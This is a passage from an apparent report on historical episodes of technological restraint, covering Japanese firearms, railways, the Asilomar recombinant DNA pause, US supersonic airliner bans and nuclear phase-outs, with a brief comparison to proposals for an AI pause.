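*Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, is the best-known account of a country that gave up a technology. Perrin wrote that the Japanese adopted firearms after Portuguese traders brought them in 1543, made them in large numbers and won major battles with them, but then returned to the sword. According to a Kirkus Reviews summary of his argument at the time, they abandoned guns after 1637 and did without them for more than 200 years, until Commodore Matthew Perry's American warships arrived in 1853. Perrin attributed the change partly to the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, who disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman. He also described how the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers from 1603, brought gunmaking under central control.

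Perrin hoped the example would encourage people who wanted to control nuclear weapons. He also thought Japan had shown that a country can stop growing economically and still live well. In *a giant step back*, a friendly review in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, Watt (1979) could not see how the story proved this.

Historians of Japan reject the story that the country disarmed. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) brings together their findings, many from local archives that Perrin had not used. The supposed disarmament began in 1588, when Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who unified the country, ordered peasants to hand over their swords, spears, bows and guns. In practice, his officials cared mainly about who carried swords, because swords distinguished warriors from everyone else. They made no concerted effort to collect firearms, and some orders expressly let peasants keep guns for hunting.

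The surviving gun counts are hard to reconcile with a country that had given up guns:

| Place | Date | Firearms |
|---|---|---|
| Main parts of the Kumamoto domain | 1634 | 1,630 held by peasants |
| Same area | 1641 | 2,173 held by peasants |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | More than 1,000 held by peasants, 200 by warriors |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1745 | 436 among 955 households |
| Same villages | 1836 | 586 |

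Even an armed revolt did not lead to lasting disarmament in the Japanese domain of Karatsu. In 1637, peasants in the south-west began the Amakusa uprising, one of the few revolts of the period in which both sides shot to kill. After the government crushed it, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels in his territory, but his successor gave them back in 1639.

The shogunate feared rebellion, and the authorities did control guns closely, by monitoring who had them and what people did with them. Lords kept registers of guns, and villages decided who could use them. One village refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish, and gave his gun to someone it trusted more. Under an ordinance of 1610, the government threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. The shogunate also had guards on the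 main roads check for guns headed for Edo, its capital.

Perrin was partly right, because Japanese gunsmiths were still making matchlocks, which are fired by a burning cord, long after European armies had stopped using them. MLIT, Japan's ministry of land and transport, says in a history of the trade that gunsmiths kept supplying the shogunate but did not develop flintlocks, percussion caps or breech-loading cartridges.

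The shogunate limited both gunmaking and foreign trade, so the lack of development could be a case of restraint. But demand had also collapsed. Japan fought no major war between the uprising and Perry's arrival, while European armies fought each other repeatedly and paid for better weapons. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, by the blogger lupusyonderboy, quotes the historians Conrad Totman, who wrote that "guns went out of style because war ended", and Peter Lorge, who wrote that peace had made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant. Farmers needed guns to scare off or kill boars, and matchlocks did that well enough. Even without controls, a Japanese gunsmith who invented a better musket in 1750 would have had few buyers.

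### Whether foreign threats ended the restraint

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers favor new technology more when falling behind could get them invaded. Japan after 1853 is the clearest example. After Perry's ships arrived, the shogunate and the great lords concluded that they needed modern weapons, and within fifteen years they were fighting one another with imported rifles. The threat also revived the demand for guns, which two centuries of peace had removed, so the speed of the change does not prove that controls had been holding gunmakers back.

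Military defeat explains the change in policy less well in Russia. Nefedov finds that Nicholas wanted railways for military reasons, and the tsar ordered the Moscow line twelve years before the Crimean landings. Defeat made his ministers' caution look reckless and opened the way to foreign capital, but Nicholas, the main supporter of railways, had been on the throne since 1825. Defeat hardly explains the Habsburg case. Austrian policy on steam railways changed because an emperor died, more than twenty years before the empire's great defeats by France in 1859 and Prussia in 1866.

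Britain defeated China in 1842, and British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860, but the court went on refusing railways. Officials expected an invader to use the tracks, and for years this was one of the main arguments against building them. Opinion began to shift after a war with France in 1884 and 1885. In 1889 the court approved a trunk line from near Beijing to Hankou, and the next year it moved the money to a line towards Manchuria, where it feared Russia. Defeat by Japan in 1895 greatly sped up this change in policy.

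Whether rulers saw a threat as a reason to build a railway or to block it seems to have depended on who would control the line. Nicholas built his Moscow line with state money to keep it in government hands. The Qing also wanted control, but could rarely pay for railways themselves. After 1895 they accepted foreign loans, and provincial gentry and merchants then campaigned to take the lines back. In 1911 the government nationalised the provincial companies so that it could borrow abroad to build the lines, and protests broke out in Sichuan. It sent troops there from Hubei, and that October soldiers still in Hubei mutinied and started the revolution that ended the dynasty.

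## The pause on recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked for a halt to experiments that they and their colleagues were about to do themselves, whereas Francis I and the Qing court had held back machines that other people wanted to build. Other researchers went along with the halt, and it became the standard example of scientists restraining their own work, though it was shorter and narrower than its reputation suggests.

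### What biologists had learned to do

Almost all living things read DNA in the same way, so a bacterium can in principle make a human protein if someone gives it the right gene. By the early 1970s biochemists had enzymes that cut DNA at particular points. One left "sticky ends", which would join to any DNA cut the same way, whatever species it came from. Biologists call the joined molecules recombinant DNA. A researcher could attach a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, and put it into a cell of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which would multiply into billions overnight.

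The commercial possibilities were clear early. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes a November 1969 PhD proposal by Peter Lobban, a Stanford University student, to use bacteria to mass-produce human hormones.

Safety concerns arose over an experiment planned by another Stanford student, Janet Mertz. Working under the biochemist Paul Berg, she intended to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*. She described the plan on a summer course in 1971, and the instructor, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg and insisted that he stop. Pollack feared that the bacteria would escape, settle in people's intestines and spread a cancer-causing gene. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he could not rule it out, and he called off the experiment. Many of his colleagues had never considered the risk. *Asilomar Conference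 on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) quotes a microbiologist who recalled that most early researchers came from biochemistry and did not know the usual precautions against infection.

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and their colleagues got *E. coli* to copy genes from a frog. Other laboratories began asking Cohen for his plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some were planning the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up, and Berg was "really shocked".

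### The Berg letter

Berg's committee published its request in the journal Science on 26 July 1974. In Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the signatories asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to produce toxins, where they did not already have it
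- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The signatories asked researchers only to weigh carefully any plans to put other animal genes into bacteria, so they did not ask anyone to defer the kind of work that later produced insulin. Some laboratories nevertheless stopped more work than they were asked to. The signatories also wanted the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

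The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so the description can only mean that no breach came to light. The Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to apply genetics to biological weapons, and outsiders could not know what its scientists did.

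### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with about 150 participants and 16 journalists. After four days, most of the scientists agreed that research should resume under safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and defined four levels of containment.

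Researchers joining DNA from two bacteria that already exchanged genes in nature needed little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench. Experiments with frog genes required safety cabinets and the safest available bacteria. Those with monkey or human genes required a laboratory at negative air pressure, because DNA from warm-blooded animals was more likely to carry a virus that could infect people. The highest level of containment added airlocks and showers. Participants were most encouraged by the idea of biological containment, which meant breeding bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

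The Asilomar statement still asked scientists to defer three kinds of work: cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. It ended the pause for all other experiments, with stricter safety precautions for riskier ones.

In June 1976 the NIH turned the scheme into detailed guidelines with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. For EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals. Anyone cloning random pieces of human DNA needed P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2, and few laboratories could meet either standard.

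Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected to Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory in the city. In July 1976 the city council called for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments, which it later extended, and appointed a board of local residents. The board heard from scientists on both sides for months, then recommended that the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. The council agreed in February 1977 and wrote the rules into a city ordinance that applied to companies as well as universities.

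Many people expected Congress to follow with legislation. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* counts sixteen bills over the next few years to regulate the research, none of which became law. Meanwhile, no evidence of danger emerged. In one test, published in 1979, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus proved far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in 1980, and within a few years most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

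### How much the pause delayed

| Date | Event | Months after the Berg letter |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Berg letter | 0 |
| November 1974 | Stanford applies for a patent on the technique | 4 |
| February 1975 | Asilomar meeting | 7 |
| April 1976 | Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson found Genentech | 21 |
| June 1976 | NIH guidelines | 23 |
| February 1977 | Cambridge ends its moratorium | 31 |
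| August 1978 | Genentech and its partners make human insulin in bacteria | 49 |
| October 1982 | US regulators approve the insulin for sale | 99 |

The strict pause lasted seven months. Counting the wait for firm rules, it lasted nearly two years, though many laboratories had resumed work under the Asilomar recommendations by then. Scientists working on tumour viruses waited longest, because the guidelines kept most of their cloning experiments at the strictest containment levels until the 1979 revision took effect. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, soon decided that the whole exercise had been a mistake.

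The pause had no obvious effect on the development of human insulin. It ended more than a year before Genentech was founded, and the company produced human insulin only 28 months after its founding. The guidelines, however, influenced which team succeeded first. Genentech's partners built the insulin gene from chemicals, and synthetic DNA faced much lighter rules than DNA from human cells. A rival team from Harvard had to take its human material to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a military research site in England, where it found that it had cloned rat insulin by mistake. Axel Ullrich, from a competing group at UCSF, went to France to work on the human gene.

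Genentech had other advantages. According to a case study in the National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995), university researchers, unlike companies, had to divide their effort between commercial goals, general scientific questions and the training of students. The rules probably delayed Genentech's rivals by some months, but the rivals may well have lost anyway.

Comparing countries doesn't help much in estimating what would have happened without the pause, because British scientists also stopped and most countries doing this research soon adopted similar guidelines.

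### Breaches and the behaviour of companies

The best-known breach happened during the race to clone the insulin gene. By early 1977 Ullrich, at UCSF, had cloned the rat gene in a plasmid that the NIH's advisory committee had approved in January but the director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan reports that the group learned of the violation on 1 March. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after his department chairman discussed the matter with a senior NIH official, and repeated the work with a different plasmid, which the NIH certified on 18 April. The laboratory heads announced their success on 23 May without mentioning the breach. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) made the breach news on campus in October, when other scientists were asking how UCSF had finished so quickly.

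Cook-Deegan calls the violation inadvertent, and it seems to have endangered nobody. The replacement plasmid was less safe than the original, which the NIH certified that July. But the breach came only months after the guidelines, when commercial profit already looked possible, and the university did not tell the public about it unprompted.

Cook-Deegan also covers a Harvard laboratory that worked without the required NIH agreement, and a more serious case in 1980. In Israel and Italy, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into patients with an inherited blood disease without his university's approval. Cline lost federal grants as a result.

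The guidelines had no legal force over companies that took no NIH money. Eli Lilly, the largest American insulin maker, nevertheless stopped its recombinant work until after Asilomar, and later asked the NIH for permission to grow insulin-producing bacteria in batches of more than ten litres. Lilly had good reason to cooperate, because it needed government approval to sell the insulin and an accident could have revived the bills in Congress. The line between company and university research was not always clear. When Boyer's group made the hormone somatostatin in bacteria in 1977, UCSF reportedly sent the NIH no safety agreement, because Genentech had paid for the work.

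### Why scientists complied

Only a few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and most of their leaders knew each other. The laboratories also depended on a small number of suppliers. Cohen sent out his plasmid on condition that recipients not use it for the experiments that worried him, which gave him some control over their work.

The National Library of Medicine stresses the power of the NIH, which funded the vast majority of the projects and could withdraw its support. That power better explains why scientists followed the NIH's later guidelines than why they followed Berg's letter of July 1974. The NIH had no rules to enforce when the letter appeared, so a scientist who ignored it risked their reputation and perhaps a future grant.

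The pause's short duration probably mattered more at that stage. The letter promised a meeting within months, and as long as rivals also waited, nobody lost a discovery to them. There was also very little money to lose. Stanford's patent application shows that some people already expected profits, but the university could file it without anyone doing a forbidden experiment. By the tests set out earlier in this report, the pause deserves credit for stopping feasible work that scientists wanted to do. But it faced weak economic pressure, and by the time that pressure was strong, the NIH was already relaxing the rules.

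### Whether the agenda was too narrow

Critics have long complained that the organisers treated recombinant DNA only as a laboratory safety problem. In 1969, scientists at Harvard had warned about the social consequences of manipulating human genes, and Ethan Signer, who taught Mertz at MIT, had asked who would decide how to use such techniques and on whom. The Asilomar meeting did not take up those questions or biological weapons. One participant later regretted that it had done "little or nothing" about the effects of big business on universities and society.

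The harshest version of this view is that the scientists kept the agenda narrow so that they could write the rules before legislators did. They certainly knew of that risk, since lawyers at the meeting warned them about lawsuits and outside regulation. They could plausibly claim to handle the problem themselves if it was a technical one.

Berg replied that the participants had a few days to settle an urgent question, and that debating every future use of genetics would have left them with no answer. There is also a practical case for guidelines over laws. Cook-Deegan notes that it is very hard to draft language that anticipates how a technology will develop. A committee can revise its rules without waiting for a parliament, as the NIH did when the feared hazards failed to materialise.

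This is a good defence of dealing with safety first, but it does less to justify ignoring money. Stanford had applied for its patent three months before Asilomar, and Yi finds that Berg already knew about the university's efforts. Commercial control of the technique was therefore already a problem, and the people best placed to raise it had chosen not to.

### The fiftieth anniversary and mirror bacteria

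By 2025 historians were less inclined to celebrate Asilomar. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that its specific rules mattered less than its model of scientists governing themselves, which later generations had turned into almost a myth. Scientists who gathered in California for the anniversary also faced a problem that the 1975 rules were not designed for, because those rules assumed that everything would stay in the laboratory. John Marken of Caltech told NPR that researchers now want to design microbes that live outdoors, for example in concrete, where they would repair cracks (Greenfieldboyce, 2025).

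A closer modern parallel began in December 2024, when 38 scientists warned against building mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can take a left-handed or right-handed form, and organisms consistently use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that limit natural bacteria might be unable to attack it.

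Nobody can build a mirror organism yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that it could become possible in ten to thirty years and describes policy discussions as still emerging. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want a ban or heavy restrictions. Almost everyone in the field opposes making the complete organism, but *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) finds that preventing it is harder than this agreement suggests. Individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs, and scientists have to decide which steps towards a living cell are too risky.

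The appeal against making mirror bacteria has come much earlier in the technology's development than Berg's did, which gives governments time to act before companies have invested heavily. It can't yet count as a successful restraint, because making a mirror bacterium isn't yet feasible and the profits are in mirror molecules rather than bacteria.

### Asilomar as a model for AI

In October 2026, as some AI industry leaders called for a slowdown, the radio programme Here & Now compared AI with recombinant DNA in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026). In a letter in Newsday's *Musings* (2026), a reader urged AI companies and scientists to hold a meeting like Asilomar and agree on voluntary safety rules.

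AI development resembles recombinant DNA research in 1974 in that a few organisations lead the field and some of the people warning about it are building it. But Berg's colleagues had no customers or shareholders, and most of them relied on a public agency that could cut off their grants. AI companies have customers and shareholders, and no single funder can make them stop.

It was also easier to see how the 1974 pause would end than how an AI pause would. Biologists could weaken bacteria, measure how many survived and feed them to mice. Researchers have no equally accepted test for whether an advanced AI system is safe, so an AI pause that waited for one could last much longer than seven months and cost the companies taking part far more. Asilomar is decent evidence that competitors can agree to stop briefly while they write rules, but it is little evidence of whether they would keep to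 a long pause with large revenues at stake.

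## Supersonic airliners in the United States, 1963 to 2026

The American campaign against supersonic airliners led to restrictions that have lasted much longer than the biologists' pause. In 1971 Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic transport, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the country. That ban is still in force, although the government proposed in 2026 to replace it. It is hard to say how much credit the campaigners deserve, because a supersonic airliner also failed in the Soviet Union, where nobody campaigned against it.

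### The sonic boom

An aircraft creates pressure waves that travel at the speed of sound. When it flies faster than sound, it outruns these waves, and they merge into two strong shock waves, one from the nose and one from the tail. The shock waves trail behind the aircraft in a cone, like the bow wave of a motor boat, and people on the ground hear a bang as the cone passes over them.

An aircraft produces a sonic boom for as long as it stays supersonic, not just once when it "breaks the sound barrier", as many people think. *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history from the 1970s, describes a "boom carpet" tens of miles wide under the whole supersonic part of the route. If the carpet were 50 miles wide, one flight from New York to Los Angeles would expose about 120,000 square miles to the boom.

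Engineers measure a boom by its overpressure, the sudden jump in air pressure, which they express in pounds per square foot (psf). Flying higher weakens the boom, and a heavier aircraft makes a stronger one.

### How the government came to pay for the Boeing 2707

President Kennedy committed the government to developing a supersonic transport (SST) in June 1963. Britain and France had agreed the previous November to build Concorde together, the Soviet Union was working on the Tupolev Tu-144, and Pan American had just taken options on six Concordes. Officials feared for American prestige and airliner exports. The Air Force also wanted the technology, having recently lost its B-70 supersonic bomber to budget cuts.

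According to American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde* (2025), it was clear from the start that no private company could risk the money to develop a supersonic airliner. Under Kennedy's plan, taxpayers would cover 75 percent of the development cost, and their share later rose to about 90 percent. The government took its market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had found no economic justification for the programme. The pressure to build therefore came more from national rivalry and an industry that wanted a federal contract than from expected profits.

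HistoryLink reports that airlines ordered 122 aircraft. But these orders only reserved places in the delivery queue, and an airline could still back out.

At the end of 1966 the FAA chose Boeing's design, later called the 2707, over Lockheed's. Boeing planned wings that would swing back for supersonic flight, but dropped them 22 months later because the machinery was too heavy. The FAA then chose a large aircraft with a louder boom over a small one that would lose money. An official told the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The design grew to 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target.

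### The Oklahoma City test

The FAA had already tested sonic booms on Oklahoma City. Between 3 February and 30 July 1964, Air Force jets produced 1,253 booms over the city, usually eight a day, starting at seven in the morning. The city was unusually receptive to the tests. Many residents worked at an Air Force base or an FAA centre nearby, and the chamber of commerce had held a dinner to celebrate the city's selection.

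Interviewers found that 73 percent of residents thought they could live with eight booms a day indefinitely, while about a quarter said they could not. The FAA stressed the majority. But if airline routes had exposed 40 million Americans to similar booms and they had reacted the same way, about 10 million would have found them unacceptable. The test probably understated the problem, because it included no booms at night and its booms averaged 1.3 psf, weaker than those expected from Boeing's final design.

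More than 15,000 people complained, and residents filed over 4,600 damage claims, mostly for broken glass and cracked plaster. The FAA rejected 94 percent of the claims. Mike Monroney, an Oklahoma senator who had been one of the SST's main supporters, received hundreds of angry letters about this and turned against the programme.

### From Lundberg to the Coalition Against the SST

Until about 1966 the opposition depended largely on the Swedish aeronautical expert Bo Lundberg, according to Suisman's *The Great Boomdoggle*. One of Lundberg's articles interested William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist. In March 1967 Shurcliff and the biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom.

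Shurcliff ran the league in his evenings and weekends, and addressed its newsletters with a machine he had built from wood, hinges and rubber bands. The league grew to about 4,000 members. He sent press releases and maps of the "bang zones" under likely routes to about 200 newspapers. His handbook on the SST sold more than 100,000 copies.

President Nixon ordered two reviews of the programme in 1969. Most of the officials on one review reported unfavourably, and the outside experts on the other, led by the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended cancelling the development contracts. Nixon went ahead with the programme anyway that September. His only concession was a promise that the SST would not fly supersonically over the United States. This weakened the campaign somewhat, but it also hurt the aircraft's prospects, because the FAA had based many of its market forecasts on overland flights.

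The opponents now talked more about airport noise, pollution and money. Garwin told Congress that one SST would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off at once. Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, testified in May 1970 that exhaust from a fleet of 500 might damage the ozone layer. Scientists later revised the chemistry behind his warning, but because it came from a senior official, it gave credibility to what had been a fringe worry.

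The engineer Laurence Moss brought the environmental groups together in the Coalition Against the SST, which also sought support from people who cared mainly about public spending. The coalition helped persuade fifteen prominent economists, from the free-market Milton Friedman to the liberal John Kenneth Galbraith, to oppose the project publicly. When the administration sent members of Congress a map of the contracts their states would receive, the coalition distributed another showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back. William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat famous for attacking wasteful spending, led the opposition in the Senate.

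| Vote on SST funding | Chamber | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1970 | House | 176 | 172 |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | 41 | 52 |
| 18 March 1971 | House | 204 | 215 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | 46 | 51 |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | 37 | 58 |

Before the last vote, the administration and its allies in the House tried to revive the project. The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) reported that the Senate then voted 92 to 3 to approve termination payments to the manufacturers and airlines. By then the government had spent nearly $1 billion.

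Suisman thinks the boom was the key to the campaign's victory, whereas *The Supersonic Transport* concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money. Both can be right, because the boom brought the campaign its members and publicity, but Nixon had already promised to keep it away from American homes, so it is unlikely to have decided the final votes by itself.

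The FAA turned Nixon's promise into law in 1973. According to its *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of boom, so the agency banned supersonic speeds rather than limiting the boom, with exceptions for test flights it specially authorised. In 1978 it also barred airliners flying to or from American airports from creating booms at sea that would reach the shore.

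### Whether the campaign or the economics stopped the SST

Congress withdrew a subsidy but did not forbid Boeing to build the aircraft. Boeing could have continued with its own money and chose not to, which is good evidence that it expected poor returns. The vote ended the project in 1971. Without the vote, Boeing would probably have finished its prototypes, but it is much less likely that airlines would have bought a large fleet.

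Concorde's sales give some idea of how an American supersonic airliner would have fared. Sixteen airlines once held options on 74 Concordes, but Pan American and TWA dropped theirs in January 1973. They doubted that they could sell enough tickets for an aircraft that carried about 100 passengers and used more fuel than a Boeing 747, which could hold up to 452. Only Air France and British Airways, both state-owned, bought Concordes. The British and French governments wrote off billions of dollars in development costs.

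Fuel would have been an even bigger problem for the Boeing aircraft, which could not have entered service before 1978. Moss calculated that it would burn 0.33 pounds of fuel per seat for each mile, about twice as much as a 747. Between New York and London, it would have used roughly 170 gallons per seat, compared with 85 for a 747. The extra fuel would have cost about $10 per seat at the early 1970s price of about 12 cents a gallon, and over $75 at the 1980 price of around 90 cents. The price rise makes a later American success harder to imagine, though it cannot explain why Pan American and TWA withdrew, since they did so months before the oil crisis of October 1973.

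The overland ban also contributed to Concorde's failure. The FAA issued it about two months after the two airlines pulled out, but American Heritage notes that it was already clear Concorde would have to stay below the speed of sound over land. Braniff had to fly Concordes at subsonic speed between Washington and Dallas in 1979 and 1980, which gave passengers little reason to choose them. But the ban left open the North Atlantic, the best market in the world for a fast airliner, and Concorde won no private buyers even there. Its costs were therefore probably a bigger obstacle than the ban.

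The Soviet Tu-144 comes closest to showing how a supersonic airliner would fare without a ban or a campaign against it. The state paid for it, and no independent press or legislature could stop it. It first flew in December 1968, two months before Concorde. One broke up in the air at the Paris Air Show in 1973. The state airline, Aeroflot, began carrying passengers on it from Moscow to Alma-Ata, almost entirely over land, in November 1977. Aeroflot ended the passenger service in June 1978, after about 55 flights and shortly after a newer version had crashed on a test flight. The aircraft burned a great deal of fuel and often broke down.

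The Soviet government tolerated sonic booms, faced no organised protest and did not need a profit, yet it kept its supersonic passenger service going for only seven months. This weakens the claim that campaigners deprived Americans of supersonic travel. However, the Tu-144 was a much worse aircraft than Concorde, so its record does not show how a reliable aircraft would have done on overland routes.

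A later American programme, the High Speed Civil Transport, also relied largely on government money. Boeing abandoned it because ordinary travellers could not have afforded the tickets. Its designers also had to plan around the overland ban, so economics was not the only reason it failed. The ban probably kept very few airliners out of American skies in its first decades, but it made each new attempt less attractive.

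### Research on quieter aircraft

The FAA's ban applied to speed rather than noise, so a company that built a quiet supersonic airliner still could not have flown it over land. Like other limits on deployment, the ban slowed development because it removed much of the reward for reducing the boom. The ban also made evidence harder to collect. The FAA needed to know how much boom people would accept, but it authorised private supersonic flights only in isolated test areas. By mid-2026 it had issued just four authorisations, the first in 2003. The low number also suggests few companies were interested.

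The ban did give government researchers a clear goal. NASA's experimental X-59 is shaped to keep its shock waves from merging, so people below should hear something like a car door closing 20 feet away. It first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026 (Hatfield, 2026, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*). NASA took ownership of it from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, in November and is preparing to measure its noise (Ryan, 2026, *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft*).

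The start-up Boom Supersonic has taken another approach, known as Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends a descending shock wave upwards. If the aircraft flies high enough and only slightly faster than sound, the shock wave turns back before it reaches the ground. Boom demonstrated this in February 2025 with a small test aircraft. The technique works only up to about Mach 1.3 (1.3 times the speed of sound), while Concorde cruised at about Mach 2.

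### The order of 2025 and the proposed rule

President Trump signed an executive order on 6 June 2025, the White House's *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, that gave the FAA 180 days to repeal the ban. The FAA missed that deadline, which fell in December. On 30 June 2026 it announced a proposal to replace the speed limit with a limit of 0.11 psf on the overpressure at the ground. That is far below anything the SST's supporters had in mind:

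| Boom at the ground | Overpressure (psf) |
|---|---|
| Limit proposed in 2026 | 0.11 |
| Level that Kennedy's 1963 proposal expected the public to accept | 1.0 |
| Average in the Oklahoma City test | 1.3 |
| Boeing's final design, cruising | 2.0 |
| Level that the 1963 proposal compared to a nearby explosion | 2.5 |
| Boeing's final design, accelerating | 3.5 |

The FAA based the limit on measurements of flights whose shock waves had bent away from the ground, leaving at most a faint rumble. It did so because, 53 years after the original ban, it still lacked data on how much boom people would tolerate. Even an aircraft like the X-59 could not fly over land under the rule if its thump exceeded 0.11 psf.

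Researchers disagree about whether the limit is enough. William Crossley of Purdue University told Aerospace America that pressure alone doesn't determine how annoying a sound is. Victor Sparrow, an acoustics professor at Pennsylvania State University, thinks the rule will probably protect the public until better data arrive.

The proposal would formally end the ban but keep most of its protection. Boeing's old design would exceed the new limit by a factor of eighteen in cruise, and the first airliners to qualify would probably have to rely on Mach cutoff. At Mach 1.2, an airliner would spend about 30 percent less time in cruise than an ordinary jet at Mach 0.85. That is a useful saving on a coast-to-coast flight, but much less than the SST's promoters promised.

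Public comments on the FAA's proposal closed on 17 August 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The 1973 ban applies until a final rule replaces it. Congress is also considering a bill that would require the FAA to lift the ban within a year. The House passed the bill by voice vote in March, and a Senate committee approved it in July. Manufacturers also need standards for take-off and landing noise, which the FAA plans to set in a second rule. Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight* that the agency hopes to finish both rules by mid-2027.

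## Civil nuclear power

Austria built a nuclear power station, but in 1978 its voters narrowly decided not to switch it on. Other countries have closed working reactors on a timetable. Safety rules have also held nuclear power back by making new reactors more expensive, although economists disagree about how much of the increase in cost the rules caused.

A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms to make heat, which boils water to drive a generator. It is expensive to build but cheap to run, so a country that closes a working reactor gives up cheap electricity. Banning new reactors may sacrifice very little, depending on what they would have cost.

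### Referendums in Austria and Italy

Austrian utilities started building a reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream of Vienna, in 1972. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky backed the plant and, as protests grew, put it to a referendum on 5 November 1978. He hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who supported nuclear power a reason to vote against it. The opponents won with 50.5 percent, a margin of about 30,000 out of 3.2 million votes. Kreisky stayed on, and the next month parliament banned nuclear power stations unless voters approved them in another referendum.

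The owners kept the plant in working order until 1985, hoping for a second vote. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 made such a vote very hard to win. Utilities also built a power station at nearby Dürnrohr, which burned coal until 2019. This is one of the clearest cases of restraint, because the reactor was complete and its owners wanted to run it, but the vote and the law that followed stopped them. The result has lasted 48 years, though it would have gone the other way if one voter in 200 had switched sides.

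In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, about 80 percent of Italian voters chose to repeal a rule that let the central government pick reactor sites when local councils failed to agree. No question on the ballot concerned closing the existing plants, but the government had closed them all by 1990. Silvio Berlusconi's government later planned new reactors. In a second referendum in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, 94 percent voted against nuclear power.

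The votes kept reactors out of Italy for more than three decades, but they shifted some of the generation to countries such as France. Italy became one of Europe's largest consumers of power from reactors in neighbouring countries, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026).

### Germany's phase-out

Germans had protested against nuclear power since the 1970s, and fallout from Chernobyl reached much of the country. In 1998 the Social Democrats formed a government with the Greens, who wanted to close every reactor. The government negotiated terms with the utilities and put them into law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing reactor could generate, based on a working life of about 32 years. The last reactor would have closed around 2022.

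In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of twelve years. The Fukushima accident began months later, on 11 March 2011, and an estimated 250,000 people joined protests across Germany in the following weeks. Merkel suspended the extension almost immediately and took the oldest reactors offline. That summer parliament set a closing date for each reactor, with the last due to shut at the end of 2022.

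| Date | Reactors closed | Capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 8 | 8.4 |
| 2015 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 2017 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 2019 | 1 | 1.4 |
| December 2021 | 3 | 4.1 |
| April 2023 | 3 | 4.1 |

When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the German government let the last three reactors run for an extra three and a half months, until 15 April 2023. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the utilities deserved some compensation for the 2011 reversal, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

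### What the phase-out cost

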